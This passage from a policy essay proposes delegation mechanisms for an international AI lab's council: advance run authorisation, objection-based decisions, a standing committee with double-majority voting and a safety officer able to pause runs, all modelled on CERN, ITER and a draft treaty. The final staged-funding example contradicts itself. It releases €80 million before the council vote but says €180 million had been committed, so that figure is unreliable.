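According to CERN, its Council in 2026 approved the draft budget for 2027 and an overall strategy for 2027 to 2031, but only took note of the resources plan. This let the Council commit to a direction without fixing every later figure. An AI lab's council could likewise approve one year's research in detail and the next two in outline. The director could then start any run costing less than €50 million and exceed an approved run's budget by up to 20%.

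The plan could also authorise certain technical changes in advance. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a developer would submit all the code and data for a monitored run beforehand, and the technical body would approve a set of small changes. The developer could then make those changes during training and would only have to report them.

The main weakness is that cost is a poor measure of danger. A €5 million run on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a €100 million run on translation. A director could also train a model for €45 million and then spend another €45 million training it further as a separate run. Scher and colleagues deal with this by setting the limit for further training of an existing model at one-tenth of the limit for a new one. But they note that models trained with the same amount of computation are improving rapidly, so any limit would soon need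 revision.

#### Decisions that stand unless the council objects

The director could also announce a decision and carry it out unless enough members objected within, say, ten working days. The result would depend on how many objections were required. Suppose four of a lab's 12 members supported a decision, five opposed it and three did not reply. If the decision needed approval from two-thirds of all members, it would fall four votes short. If stopping it took seven objections, it would go ahead. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the council members approve them.

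A member state's silence on a proposal is poor evidence that it consents. A small country's ministry may have only one official who follows the lab, and a director could send a contentious proposal during the August holidays or among thirty routine ones. The council could limit the number of notices and require the head of safety to comment on each. It would also need something like ESA's 12-month rule to stop the director from making a small change to a rejected proposal and sending it again the following week. The director would have to wait until the deadline for objections had passed before doing anything irreversible, such as publishing a model.

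#### A standing committee

A committee could decide urgent matters between council meetings. CERN's Finance Committee has some of this power, since its terms of reference let it take certain decisions itself as well as advise the Council (CERN, 2022). It unanimously approved eleven contracts worth 75.1 million Swiss francs in total, including two for the CMS experiment worth 50 million together (Malmberg, *FC Report*, 2019). An AI lab's committee could approve purchases of processors in the same way.

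CERN's committee includes every member state, so it is not much easier to assemble than the Council. A committee of five could hold a secure video call within a day, but the other seven governments in a 12-member lab would want to know who chose the five. Its members might also become too sympathetic to a director they spoke to every week. Rotating the seats would reduce both problems, but members would leave just as they had learned how the lab worked.

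The large funders would probably insist on permanent seats or extra votes. CERN has dealt with this through a double majority, which counts both member states and their contributions. CERN's *Voting Rules* (2002) covers an additional double-majority procedure for the Finance Committee, and the 2017 paper on the financial rules gives one requirement, apparently for the committee's vote, as two-thirds of all member states plus 51% of the contributions. Under that requirement, in a 12-member lab whose largest funders paid 28%, 20% and 16%, the two largest could not block a decision by themselves, because the other ten would pay 52%. They could block it if a state that paid 4% joined them, because the remaining nine would pay 48%.

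#### A safety officer who reports to the council

ITER already has independent officials who report only to its Council. Besides the management assessor, the ITER Agreement provides for a Financial Audit Board, to which the Council appoints one person from each member for three years. These auditors may not take instructions from any member. But they mostly examine accounts after the organisation has spent the money, and the assessor comes every two years. A safety officer at an AI lab would have to see test results as they arrived and attend the meetings where staff planned training runs.

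The officer could pause a run until the council or its committee had considered the problem. That power could make the officer a second director, whose consent every team would seek before doing anything unusual. The officer might also pause too many runs, since everyone would blame them for an accident but nobody would blame them for a delay. The council could limit each pause to a week, unless the council voted to extend it.

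Even a good safety officer would depend on the staff for information. If researchers expected the officer to report every doubt to 12 governments, they might stop writing their doubts down. After several years of working alongside the researchers, the officer might also come to share their confidence in their models. CFG proposes legal protection for whistleblowers, which would let staff warn the council without relying on the director or the officer.

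### The July request with all four arrangements

If the lab combined these arrangements, it could release the €200 million in stages, and the director would no longer have to choose between waiting for all of it and going without. The research plan might allow an overrun of 20%, so the director could spend the first €20 million immediately. The standing committee could release another €60 million within a week if the safety officer reported no serious problem. The council would then decide on the remaining €120 million at an extraordinary meeting, after members had had ten days to read the papers. By then the lab would know more about whether the model was still improving.

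The council would vote after the lab had committed €180 million to the run, so delegates with doubts might approve the rest to avoid appearing to waste that money. The committee could reduce this pressure by releasing its €60 million in smaller amounts, each of which would have to produce a useful model even if the council refused to pay for more.
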